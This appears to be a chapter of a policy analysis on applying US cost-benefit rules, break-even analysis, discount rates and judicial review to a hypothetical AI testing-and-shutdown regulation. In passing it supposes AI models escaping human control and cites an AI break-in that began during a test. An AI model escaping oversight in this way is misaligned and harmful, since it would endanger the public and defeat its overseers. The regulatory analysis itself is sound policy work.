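At these rates, preventing a disaster in the distant future has little present value. A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 100 years is worth about $52 million today at 3 percent and little more than $1 million at 7 percent. At 2 percent it is worth about $138 million, and the declining rates in the 2023 version would have raised that figure further.

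OMB based its 2023 discount rate on the average return on long-term government debt over 30 years, after inflation. It raised the rate from the draft's 1.7 percent to 2.0 percent after changing how it adjusted for inflation. Some critics wanted the rate to reflect returns on capital. OMB answered that investors in capital earn extra for taking risks, and that their returns may also reflect market power. Other critics cited the choices of used-car buyers and retiring soldiers, which imply rates as high as 20 or 54 percent. OMB replied that such choices may reflect mistakes or missing information.

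The discount rate matters less for loss of control than for climate change if the danger is close. A $1 billion benefit ten years away is worth about $820 million today at 2 percent and $744 million at 3 percent, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about the probability of losing control. The rate becomes important if an agency wants to count the future generations who would never be born if a loss of control caused human extinction.

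Some commenters asked OMB to stop giving future people less weight simply because they live later. OMB declined, partly because people's preference for the present may be a rational response to the risk of their own death or to "societal extinction risk". On this reasoning, a higher chance of extinction justifies discounting the future more, because society might not exist to enjoy a distant benefit. That makes sense for a bridge or a pension, but not for a rule that would itself reduce the chance of extinction.

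#### Aversion to risk

Suppose a family has a one-in-100 chance of losing a $300,000 house. Its expected loss is $3,000, but it might pay up to $4,000 to remove the risk. Economists call this risk aversion, and they call the $4,000 the certainty equivalent, the sure loss that the family considers as bad as the risk. An agency would normally count the benefit of removing the risk as $3,000 under the 2003 circular, but could have counted it as $4,000 under the 2023 version.

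OMB recommended a similar approach in 1996, before it wrote the first Circular A-4. It made an exception for rules that have only modest effects on each person, since risk aversion makes little difference in those cases. A catastrophic AI loss of control would not fit that exception because it would severely harm a great many people at once, and no insurer could spread the loss.

Dudley, a former head of OIRA, objected to this change among others (Dudley 2023). In passages that OMB quotes, she wrote that analysts should use the average result over many trials because regulations affect large populations. She also called risk aversion a mental habit that can lead to irrational choices. OMB answered that standard economic theory treats risk aversion as rational, and that she might have confused it with loss aversion, the tendency to treat losses differently from equal gains.

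Dudley's argument about averages works well for car crashes, because thousands occur each year and the results even out, but poorly for a disaster that could happen only once and affect everyone, because there would be no later trials to make up the loss.

A group of 29 business organizations called the presumption of risk aversion arbitrary and cited criticisms of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats even when the evidence is uncertain. OMB replied that the two are distinct because people generally understand the precautionary principle to recommend more caution than would maximize welfare, while a certainty equivalent only measures how much people dislike a risk.

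The stronger objection, from Arthur Fraas and other commenters, was that agencies rarely calculate certainty equivalents and that doing so is highly impractical. OMB responded by adding the mathematics to the final text. But the method requires a starting probability, so it could not have solved the main problem with loss of control.

#### Unknown probabilities and irreversible harm

Under the 2003 circular, agencies may present a range of plausible scenarios without giving each one a probability if the science is too uncertain to support one. Farber, writing for LawAI, says this guidance is right to recommend scenario analysis but is "in serious need of updating". He gives runaway AI and climate tipping points as examples of unprecedented events whose likelihood may be impossible to quantify.

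The 2023 revision put more emphasis on numbers. The scholars Sidney Shapiro, Amy Sinden and James Goodwin objected to quantifying uncertainty at all. OMB disagreed, saying that quantitative methods can reveal a great deal about how different rules would affect people's welfare.

Both versions also discuss when to issue a rule if some effects cannot be undone. Economists use real options analysis for this, which puts a value on being able to wait and learn more. Waiting for better evidence can save money if a rule would make companies build expensive equipment that may prove useless. Under the 2003 text, agencies must also consider any harm to the public during the delay.

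The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* criticized the 2023 draft for recommending the method only in situations such as regulating "an exhaustible resource or an endangered species". The center wanted agencies to use it much more widely and to consider how hard a regulation would be to revoke. LawAI also wanted more guidance on irreversibility, but because it was worried about harm that no later rule could repair. Both concerns are relevant to AI, but LawAI's is more serious because a strict loss of control would be permanent, whereas an agency can repeal a testing duty, though perhaps slowly.

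#### Effects outside the United States

A model that escaped human control could harm people in any country. Under the 2003 circular, an agency focuses on effects on US citizens and residents and reports effects on everyone else separately. OMB's 2023 version let agencies count effects on foreigners abroad in the main analysis in some circumstances, such as when harm to them would affect American interests or when regulating a global problem might lead other countries to regulate it too. Agencies that did so usually also had to estimate the effects on Americans separately.

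Some critics thought this was too speculative. The American Petroleum Institute and others said agencies could sometimes predict a retaliatory tariff but should not guess at foreign cooperation. The 29 business organizations argued that other countries would often benefit from American restraint without copying it. Kip Viscusi, one of the outside reviewers, thought estimates of global effects were useful but should remain supplementary. OMB answered that agencies should examine in each case whether other countries were likely to cooperate or take advantage.

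For an AI rule, what foreign developers would do matters more than whether foreign deaths are counted. A worldwide catastrophe would kill so many Americans that their deaths alone could support the rule if the catastrophe were probable enough. But OIRA could reasonably ask for evidence that foreign developers would not make the rule futile by building the same dangerous models.

#### Benefits without a dollar value

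Earthjustice and the Sierra Club worried that officials and the public would look only at the dollar totals, so they asked OMB to require a prominent warning whenever those totals left out benefits. OMB refused, but it told agencies to describe important unquantified effects in words as well as listing them in a table. It also suggested highlighting the most important ones, based on factors such as how many people they would affect and whether they could be reversed. An agency writing an AI rule could have highlighted a permanent loss of control as the most important effect.

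### The proposals on catastrophic risk

LawAI began asking for guidance on catastrophic risk before OMB published its draft. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, defined such risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He wrote that no public cost-benefit analysis of a federal regulation had tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics or of regulating a hostile general AI. He proposed three remedies:

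- an amendment to Circular A-4 on how to analyze rules that affect catastrophic and existential risks;
- a set of nonbinding principles that would encourage agencies to keep a list of such risks and look for ways to reduce them;
- an executive order requiring each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan, with expert estimates of each risk's probability and size.

The principles and the order were meant to make agencies pay attention to these risks. Under the amendment, an agency proposing a rule was to quantify the rule's costs and benefits as far as possible and add a detailed argument in words.

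Phillips-Robins considered basing the amendment on the precautionary principle instead. Under one version, called maxmin, a policymaker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, a policymaker following maxmin would reject a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives because it has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maxmin also doesn't help a policymaker choose when regulating and not regulating could both be catastrophic. A rule that slows AI down could make it less likely to destroy humanity, but could also delay cures it might find for the worst diseases.

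He also denied that unknown probabilities prevent cost-benefit analysis. People who say they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack still decide whether to take the subway, and would stay home if they thought an attack was likely. Officials face a similar choice, and if they do nothing, they are betting that the danger is small enough to accept. In his view, agencies already use probabilities, whether or not they admit it, and should try to improve their estimates.

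Phillips-Robins is right that a decision not to regulate AI also depends on a judgment about the odds, but that does not make the agency's estimate reliable. Adopting a rule shows only that officials think the danger is large enough to justify the cost. OIRA's staff would still want to know why, and would find it hard to check a figure based mainly on expert opinion. Farber's scenarios avoid false precision but give OIRA no way to compare a rule's benefits with its costs.

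The amendment required a qualitative argument because Phillips-Robins did not fully trust numerical estimates either. Some disasters follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. In pandemics, for example, the few worst outbreaks account for most of the deaths, so an average based on ordinary years can be badly wrong. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions a fat-tailed risk has an infinite expected cost, which would imply spending nearly all of a country's income to prevent it.

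When the estimated loss is enormous, a rule can look worthwhile even if it barely reduces the risk. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million, enough to justify many expensive rules. Phillips-Robins argues that the larger the claimed benefit, the more skeptical officials should be of the estimate. If an analysis depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, the agency should also have to explain in ordinary language why the danger is plausible.

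#### What OMB accepted

OMB's April 2023 draft included a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023) welcomed the footnote but asked OMB to set a minimum period that every analysis must cover, and to define "important" and "likely" effects in a way that includes very improbable catastrophes. It also asked OMB to consider a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm and to give more guidance on what to do when different models produce different results.

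OMB's final *Circular No. A-4* (2023) called for analyses long enough to cover all the important effects a rule was likely to have, but set no minimum number of years. It lowered the discount rate for distant effects without adopting zero as the standard rate for irreversible harm. It has sections on long-term discounting and on the economic value of uncertain outcomes, but none of its headings mentions catastrophic or existential risk.

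Its guidance on break-even analysis helped most directly with catastrophic risk. If an agency could estimate the damage from a disaster but not how much a rule would change its likelihood, it could calculate how much the rule "would need to reduce the probability of a catastrophic event" to be worth its cost. This gave agencies a recognized way to present such a rule without first estimating the probability.

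Winter and colleagues also asked OMB to treat any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk as belonging to the first group of significant rules, whatever its direct cost. This could have revealed dangers in rules that looked minor. It would also have required a full analysis of even a low-cost AI safety rule, giving a reluctant White House more grounds to send it back.

They praised the British government for including catastrophic risk in its discount rate, but that example supports their case less than they suggest. The British method raises the discount rate to allow for events that would wipe out a policy's returns, so benefits to future generations count for less.

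### The 2025 reversal

The 2023 circular was in use only briefly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) reports that the circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules from January 1, 2025. Trump ordered its withdrawal on January 31, 2025, in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. OMB revoked the circular and reinstated the 2003 text in February. Some accounts date the reversal from the order and others from OMB's action.

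*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) made a similar change on April 8 to the companion circular, which covers federal programs rather than regulations. It replaced the circular's 2023 version with the 1992 version.

The changes that would have helped with catastrophic risk were part of a larger and more contested revision. The 2023 circular also let agencies give a dollar more weight when it went to a poor household than to a rich one. Kenkel, an economist, argued that Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 circular were firmly based on economic efficiency, the standard approach in cost-benefit analysis. Dudley had urged OMB to rely on widely accepted principles so that the new circular would last. If OMB had made only a short addition on catastrophic risk, the circular might still have been replaced, since Trump's order was part of a broad campaign against regulation,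 but opponents would have had less to object to.

Executive Order 14192 also created a harder obstacle by requiring an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits it. Savings from the repealed rules must offset the new rule's costs. Trump had imposed a two-for-one requirement in his first term.

The offset is separate from the cost-benefit test and counts only costs. Suppose the imaginary AI rule cost developers $50 million a year and prevented expected losses of $5 billion. It would easily pass the test in Executive Order 12866, but the agency would still have to find $50 million in savings from other rules. An agency new to AI would have no outdated AI rules to repeal, so it would have to give up rules on other subjects, some of which might also protect people.

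The order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function, and the OMB director can exempt other categories. A rule might qualify if the agency presented loss of control as a security threat. But the director decides whether it qualifies, so the exemption would be most useful for a rule that the White House already wanted.

### What an agency can still do under the 2003 circular

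The 2003 circular does not prevent an agency from regulating a catastrophe of unknown probability. *Guidance Is Not Enough* points out that both the 2003 and 2023 versions warn that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". An agency can still use most of the methods that the 2023 version encouraged, though it will have to justify more of them itself.

For the imaginary rule, the agency could begin with three scenarios: a series of break-ins like the attack on Hugging Face, a longer loss of control that damaged hospitals or power grids, and a permanent global disaster. For each scenario, the agency would estimate the damage, describe the evidence, and say which steps toward it AI agents have already taken. It could ask experts for probabilities through a structured survey, which the 2003 text accepts as a way to fill gaps in data. If their answers differed widely,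 the agency should publish the whole range instead of an average that hides the disagreement.

The agency can also depart from the assumption of risk neutrality if it explains why. Its best explanation would be that nobody can insure against or recover from a permanent loss of control. It must still report results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, but it can add results at a lower rate if the rule has important effects on future generations. It can report harm to people in other countries in a separate table. It can also include a break-even calculation alongside its cost estimate, although the circular gives no example involving a catastrophe.

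OIRA's staff would probably ask why the agency should not wait for better evidence. Under the 2003 circular, an agency that goes ahead despite great uncertainty should explain why the cost of waiting, including harm to the public, is greater than the value of what it would learn. The agency could answer that developers replace their models faster than researchers can study them, and that the worst outcome would leave no chance to correct a mistake. Its answer would be stronger if the rule produced information, for instance by starting with monitoring and setting a date to reconsider the more expensive duties.

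The agency should also compare the rule with cheaper alternatives, such as voluntary testing or a duty that covers only the few most capable models. A narrower rule costs less, so it needs a smaller reduction in risk to be worthwhile and smaller savings to meet the ten-for-one requirement.

None of this requires OIRA to approve the draft. The staff could accept a careful argument based on scenarios, or call it speculation and ask for a probability that nobody can supply. The 2003 text supports either response, so the result would depend heavily on whether the President wanted the rule.

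## Putting numbers on a catastrophe that has not happened

An agency that cannot estimate the probability of AI loss of control can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much a rule must reduce that probability to be worth its cost. Suppose the imaginary testing-and-shutdown rule imposes a one-time cost of $2 billion on developers, and the agency values each death the rule prevents at $10 million.

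If the disaster would kill one million people, the loss is $10 trillion. The rule's cost is one five-thousandth of that, so its benefits equal its cost if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 percentage points. That is the total reduction, not an annual one.

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Cut in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | No cut is large enough |
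| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 5,000 |
| 340 million | $3,400 trillion | About 1 in 1.7 million |

A $2 billion rule that is certain to prevent 50 deaths fails, because it costs more than the $500 million loss it avoids. If the catastrophe could kill everyone in the United States, the rule passes even if it barely reduces the danger.

The result therefore depends mostly on the number of deaths, which is a guess. Officials could assume the largest disaster or the smallest, depending on whether they wanted the rule. With 340 million deaths, even a rule costing $1 trillion would break even by cutting the probability by 1 in 3,400. Almost any rule can pass under that assumption, since no experiment could show whether a testing requirement changes the chance of extinction by so little.

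The agency also needs some idea of how large the risk is without the rule. If the million-death disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the rule has to remove only one-fiftieth of that risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the rule's benefits don't cover its costs even if it removes the risk completely. Break-even analysis lets the agency put off estimating this probability, but someone must still judge it before the agency decides. Expert forecasts could inform that judgment.

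### What a death is worth

The $10 million in the example is a value of a statistical life. Economists usually infer this value from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB reported that most estimates of the value of a statistical life fell between about $1 million and $10 million in 2001 dollars. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), converted the upper figure to roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars, and the same conversion makes the lower figure about $1.6 million. Across that range, the cut needed to justify the rule in the million-death case runs from 1 in 800 to 1 in 8,000. This tenfold difference is much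 smaller than the effect of changing the number of deaths.

The commission published the notice to withdraw its 2024 guidance, which valued people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult value. It said the evidence came from only a few surveys, and that the guidance made a person's value fall by half on their 18th birthday. Keeping the higher figure would have raised the estimated loss from an AI catastrophe, but by less than doubling everyone's value would, because most of the victims would be adults.

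A harder problem is that a value based on small, separate risks may not fit mass death. The usual figure reflects the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs, and Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, warns against treating it as what people would pay to avoid certain death. The figure also omits the loss to friends and family, which Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, calls a plausible gap in current practice. Survivors of a catastrophe might also lose their hospitals and government. These omissions suggest that $10 million per death is too low.

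The total dollar value placed on 340 million deaths is about a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year, so Americans could not pay that much to prevent any catastrophe. The figure may still help officials compare rules, but they should not treat it as an amount worth spending.

### A disaster 30 years away

Now suppose the million-death disaster would happen in 30 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the agency divides the $10 trillion loss by 1.03 thirty times, which leaves about $4.1 trillion. The rule still costs $2 billion today, so it has to reduce the probability by more:

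| Discount rate | Loss in today's value | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | $10 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |
| 2 percent | $5.5 trillion | 0.036 percentage points |
| 3 percent | $4.1 trillion | 0.049 percentage points |
| 7 percent | $1.3 trillion | 0.15 percentage points |

The rule must be about three times as effective under the official 7 percent discount rate as under the official 3 percent rate, even though the disaster and the number of deaths are the same.

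If the disaster were 100 years away, the rule would need to cut its probability by about 17 percentage points at a 7 percent discount rate, but by only 0.14 points at 2 percent. According to *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the 2023 revision, lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent can more than double the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The same change raises the value of preventing an AI disaster 30 years away by only about a third.

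Nobody knows whether a loss of control would come in three years, in 30 years, or never, so the agency has to guess the date as well as the number of deaths. It could publish results for several dates, but it should not present the 30-year figures as more certain than the guess they are based on.

### Bomb ingredients and port workers

The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis to justify rules against terrorism. In 2011 it proposed controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can also be used as an explosive. It based its calculation on the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. In the proposal, which Sunstein quotes, the department valued each death at $6 million, added direct costs such as replacing the building, and estimated the total loss at about $1.35 billion.

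The controls would have cost $95.5 million a year. The loss was 14.1 times that amount, so the rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. This let the department leave readers to estimate how often attacks would happen. The department proposed the rule 16 years after the bombing. If attacks happened about once every 16 years, even a rule that prevented all of them would cost slightly more than it saved. But a single attack is poor evidence of a rate, and the department had left out indirect losses.

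In 2013 the Coast Guard, which is part of the same department, proposed that high-risk ports and ships use electronic readers to check workers' identity cards. It estimated that the readers would cost $26.5 million a year and that an average successful attack would cause almost $3.5 billion in losses. The rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 130.9 years, which seems like an easy test to pass.

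The Coast Guard issued its final rule on card readers in 2016, but Congress then ordered a review of the identity card program. AFPM's *TWIC Study 30 Day ICR Comments*, from fuel and chemical industry groups, quotes the department's report to Congress as concluding that the rule's benefits were "unlikely to exceed" its costs. The department also promised a fuller count of the facilities the rule would affect. After receiving another cost-benefit study in 2022, the Coast Guard delayed the requirement until May 2029 for facilities that handle dangerous cargoes in bulk or receive ships carrying them (Federal Register, 2024). The rule remains in force for facilities that receive ships certified to carry more than 1,000 passengers.

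A favorable break-even figure therefore may not settle whether a rule is worthwhile. These rules were also easier to assess than an AI rule would be, because terrorists had carried out comparable attacks and the department could estimate what one would cost. An AI agency could make a similar estimate for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would have to invent a mass-casualty scenario before estimating its cost.

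Agencies sometimes issue expensive safety rules without putting a value on the benefits. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) set minimum cybersecurity requirements for American ships and ports. The Government Accountability Office reports that the rule will cost about $1.25 billion over ten years and that the Coast Guard could not quantify or monetize its benefits. The Coast Guard described the benefits in words instead.

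### Sunstein and Farber on break-even analysis

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, thinks break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can estimate a lower or upper limit on a rule's benefits. In the million-death example, evidence that the AI rule would cut the probability by at least 1 in 5,000 would be enough to justify the rule, even if the agency didn't know whether the true figure was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.

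If an agency cannot set limits on a benefit's value, it can look for similar benefits that other officials have already valued. Sunstein argues, for example, that an injury short of death should not be worth more than the value of a statistical life. This helps little with loss of control, because the main difficulty is estimating the probability of the harm, not its value.

The agency would probably have to use what Sunstein calls a conditional justification. It could say the rule is worthwhile if a loss of control would kill a million people and the rule would lower its probability by 1 in 5,000. Sunstein admits that an agency with no more information than this is "essentially opting for precaution" or relying on a hunch. He still thinks the conditions are worth stating, because others can question them and the agency can recheck them when it learns more.

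Sunstein tests break-even analysis on a rule meant to prevent a financial crisis. The rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and estimates of the damage from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the lowest damage, the rule must cut the chance of a crisis by 1 in 30 to break even, which he concedes seems high and speculative for one rule. With the lowest cost and the highest damage, a cut of 1 in 170,000 is enough. He accepts that break-even analysis may sometimes be impossible, but he does not think the agency should then automatically refuse to regulate, since people reasonably buy insurance without knowing the odds of the loss.

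Daniel Farber doubts that agencies can set reliable upper limits when they know too little to make an estimate. He points out that officials failed to anticipate hijackers flying planes into buildings, or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Groups tend to dismiss dissenting views, and each year without a disaster makes officials more confident that none will happen. Once officials set an upper limit, they may stop thinking about anything beyond it.

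This could lead an AI agency to reject a worthwhile rule. Suppose its experts give a 90 percent chance that the rule would cut the risk of a million deaths by only 1 in 50,000, and a 10 percent chance that it would cut the risk by 1 in 200. The rule would be worth $200 million in the first case and $50 billion in the second. Weighting each value by its probability gives an expected benefit of about $5.2 billion, well above the $2 billion cost. But an agency that asked only whether the rule would probably break even would reject it, because there is a 90 percent chance that the benefits would fall short of the cost.

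Farber also worries that the method makes agencies compare a proposal only with doing nothing. In 2012 the Justice Department issued standards to prevent prison rape that would cost about $470 million a year. It calculated that the standards would need to prevent less than 1 percent of cases to break even. Some commenters said a rule that passed this test so easily should be stricter, but the department refused to tighten it. Farber thinks the break-even calculation made that refusal easier. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake by showing that a testing requirement is worthwhile without considering whether adding a monitoring requirement would be better.

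Sunstein's limited defense of the method still holds despite these objections. Stating a conditional is more honest than inventing a probability, and it shows critics which assumption to attack. Farber's criticism is more persuasive when the agency uses the result to decide whether to issue the rule, at least for loss of control, where the agency has no evidence for either limit.

### Posner, Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

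Richard Posner preferred to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its cost, even when both were rough estimates. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he considered the fear that a physics experiment on Long Island might destroy the Earth. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and an experiment with annual benefits below that should not go ahead. The result does not depend on an inflated loss, since $600 trillion is less than $100,000 for each person then alive.

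Posner also ran the calculation backward, dividing what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost. This gives the probability at which the spending would make sense. In the AI example, officials who reject the rule as too expensive must believe that it would lower the chance of a million deaths by less than 1 in 5,000. This is useful for making them defend a decision not to act, but it doesn't show that their belief is wrong.

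In 2009, Martin Weitzman argued for an infinite expected loss from climate change. His reasoning is easier to follow with deaths. Suppose a disaster that kills one million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, one that kills 10 million has a 1-in-5,000 chance, and one that kills 100 million has a 1-in-25,000 chance. The expected deaths are 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Each disaster is one-fifth as likely as the one before but kills ten times as many people, so it adds twice as much to the total expected deaths.

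Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but Weitzman measured lost well-being. In the standard formula he used, that loss grows without limit as people's consumption falls toward zero. The total therefore depends mainly on where the economist caps the loss, and scientific evidence does little to settle where the cap should be. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the other possible disasters that might be comparable to extreme climate change.

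William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied the same year that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions. If the probability of an outcome falls fast enough as the outcome gets worse, or if the loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. He also objected that, under Weitzman's formula, society would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how people behave. Governments could also cut emissions sharply if they learned that warming was worse than expected, which would make the most extreme outcomes less likely.

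Nordhaus was right that an infinite total comes from the assumptions, not the climate. His argument about learning is weaker for AI, because a loss of control could be permanent. Even with a ceiling on losses, most of the expected loss may come from the worst disasters, which the agency knows least about. An agency that publishes an expected loss should therefore show how much of it comes from the largest disaster it considered, and what the expected loss would be without that disaster.

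### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

When probabilities are unknown, some philosophers would replace expected values with maxmin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls defended maxmin only for special circumstances, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy. Gardiner would use maxmin where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the options maxmin rejects could end in disaster. Loss of control probably meets the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, since many people care a great deal about what AI might achieve.

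An agency applying maxmin in its simplest form would reject the imaginary rule. Testing and shutdown might fail, so the worst outcome with the rule is the same catastrophe as without it, plus $2 billion in wasted costs. Maxmin supports only a measure that prevents the worst outcome or makes it less severe, such as a ban on building the models, if a ban could be enforced.

A version from economics avoids this problem by comparing the worst plausible expected loss under each option. Farber describes a milder variant, which takes a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic estimates. Suppose pessimistic experts think the AI rule would cut the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $10 billion, and optimistic experts think there is no danger to reduce. The rule passes if the agency gives the pessimistic estimate more than 20 percent of the weight.

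The weight expresses how cautious the agency wants to be, so the agency doesn't have to estimate how likely the pessimists are to be right. But it must decide which pessimists to take seriously, and Farber notes that interest groups may exaggerate their scenarios to influence the result. He suggests that where costs and benefits remain uncertain, the agency could use Congress's stated goals as a tiebreaker.

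### Dangers and delays the rule could cause

The calculation must also include any harm the rule itself causes. Circular A-4 tells agencies to look for such side effects, which it calls countervailing risks. A testing duty could make developers run more tests of dangerous capabilities, and some of those tests might go wrong. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began during a test. A shutdown mechanism could give hackers a way to switch off a model that hospitals rely on. If the rule slowed careful companies more than careless ones, it could help the careless ones build the most powerful models first.

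Suppose these effects raise the probability of the million-death disaster by 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The rule's testing and shutdown duties must offset that increase, so they must cut the probability by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.02. In the extinction case, the required cut is so small that an equally small increase in danger is enough to reverse the result. Opponents can invent a small chance that the rule leads to extinction as easily as supporters can invent a small chance that it prevents it.

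The rule could also delay benefits. Suppose AI would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, and testing delays this by three months. The delay would lead to 2,500 deaths, which the agency would value at $25 billion. The rule's total cost rises to $27 billion, and it now breaks even only if it cuts the probability of a million deaths by 0.27 percentage points, or about 1 in 370. If the disaster is 30 years away and the agency uses a 7 percent discount rate, the required cut rises to about 2 percentage points, because the agency discounts the deaths from the disaster but not the patients' deaths, which happen now.

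Developers would have to show that a delay of that length was likely and that the medical benefits were real. These benefits are partly projected too, though researchers can measure whether an AI system helps find drugs. The agency could reduce the delay by exempting medical models that lack dangerous capabilities, or by letting testing run alongside other work before release.

The economist Charles Jones modeled the larger trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*, published in 2024. In his basic example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to about 4 percent. It rises again if AI also helps people live longer.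 Two officials who agree on every fact about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the rule if they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty.

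## Building a record that survives judicial review

A court reviewing an AI rule first settles whether the statute covers the rule. It then applies the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test, examining whether the agency reasoned from the evidence it had to the rule it chose. The court does not decide how much extra wealth is worth or how much risk people should accept. Bolinder (2026) insists that judges may not skip the first step, but adds that once an agency has the authority and has explained itself, a court should not block a rule just because it seems unwise.

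A court can therefore uphold a debatable rule but reject a sensible one because the agency left out a step in its reasoning. Most of the agencies that lost the cases below had left out such a step, and some could have supplied it.

### The State Farm test

The modern test comes from a dispute about seatbelts. In 1977, the federal auto safety agency ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without any action by the occupant. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new President, it canceled the order. By then, carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off. The agency said it could no longer predict enough extra seatbelt use to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

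Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
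- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise.

Judges may not supply a reason that the agency left out, and its lawyers may not add one in court.

All nine justices ruled against the agency on airbags. If detachable belts did little good, the agency could have required airbags instead, but it had not written one sentence about that option. The vote on the belts was five to four. Surveys had found that drivers used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones, but the agency doubted that this would hold for ordinary buyers. Justice White left that judgment to the agency but faulted it for overlooking drivers' inertia, since an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again.

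White also accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that the agency must then use its judgment. It could even cancel a rule without direct evidence for its conclusion. But it could not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" as a justification. It had to explain the evidence it had and, generally, why it was acting before looking for more. After the case went back, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new rule that phased in automatic protection over four years from September 1986, according to the Justice Department.

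Caputo observes that when courts review the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct. That makes a rule against an uncertain danger easier to defend under this standard than under the burden of proof in *Benzene*. *State Farm* also applies to repeals, so a careful record would give an AI rule some protection from the next administration. Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with the majority about the automatic seat belts, would have given less protection. He thought a change of administration was a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, within the limits set by Congress.

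### Predictions that courts accepted

Judges give agencies the most freedom on scientific predictions. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that radioactive waste, once sealed in underground salt, would never leak. The Commission admitted that water might get in through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be at its most deferential.

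O'Connor gave two other reasons for upholding the assumption. The commission had used it for a limited purpose, not to choose a storage method or a site. The figure was also part of a larger table that deliberately overstated other releases, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The commission had described how its assumption could fail, and its staff had modeled the flow of contaminated water.

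An agency could cite *Baltimore Gas* to seek deference for its predictions about how future AI models will behave. But in that case the Court deferred to an agency that had assumed no harm, so an administration that considered loss of control negligible could claim the same deference, provided it disclosed how it might be wrong.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to treat even a single swear word on television as potentially indecent. The FCC had no study of the harm that one word does to children. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that nobody could run such a study, because researchers would have to deliberately expose some children to indecent broadcasts and shield others. A court may fault an agency for failing to collect data that it can readily get, he wrote, but may not "insist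 upon obtaining the unobtainable".

This distinction suits AI well. An agency should not lose in court for lacking tests that nobody could run responsibly. But a court could expect it to ask for developers' logs, which could show how often AI agents break out of their limits in ordinary use.

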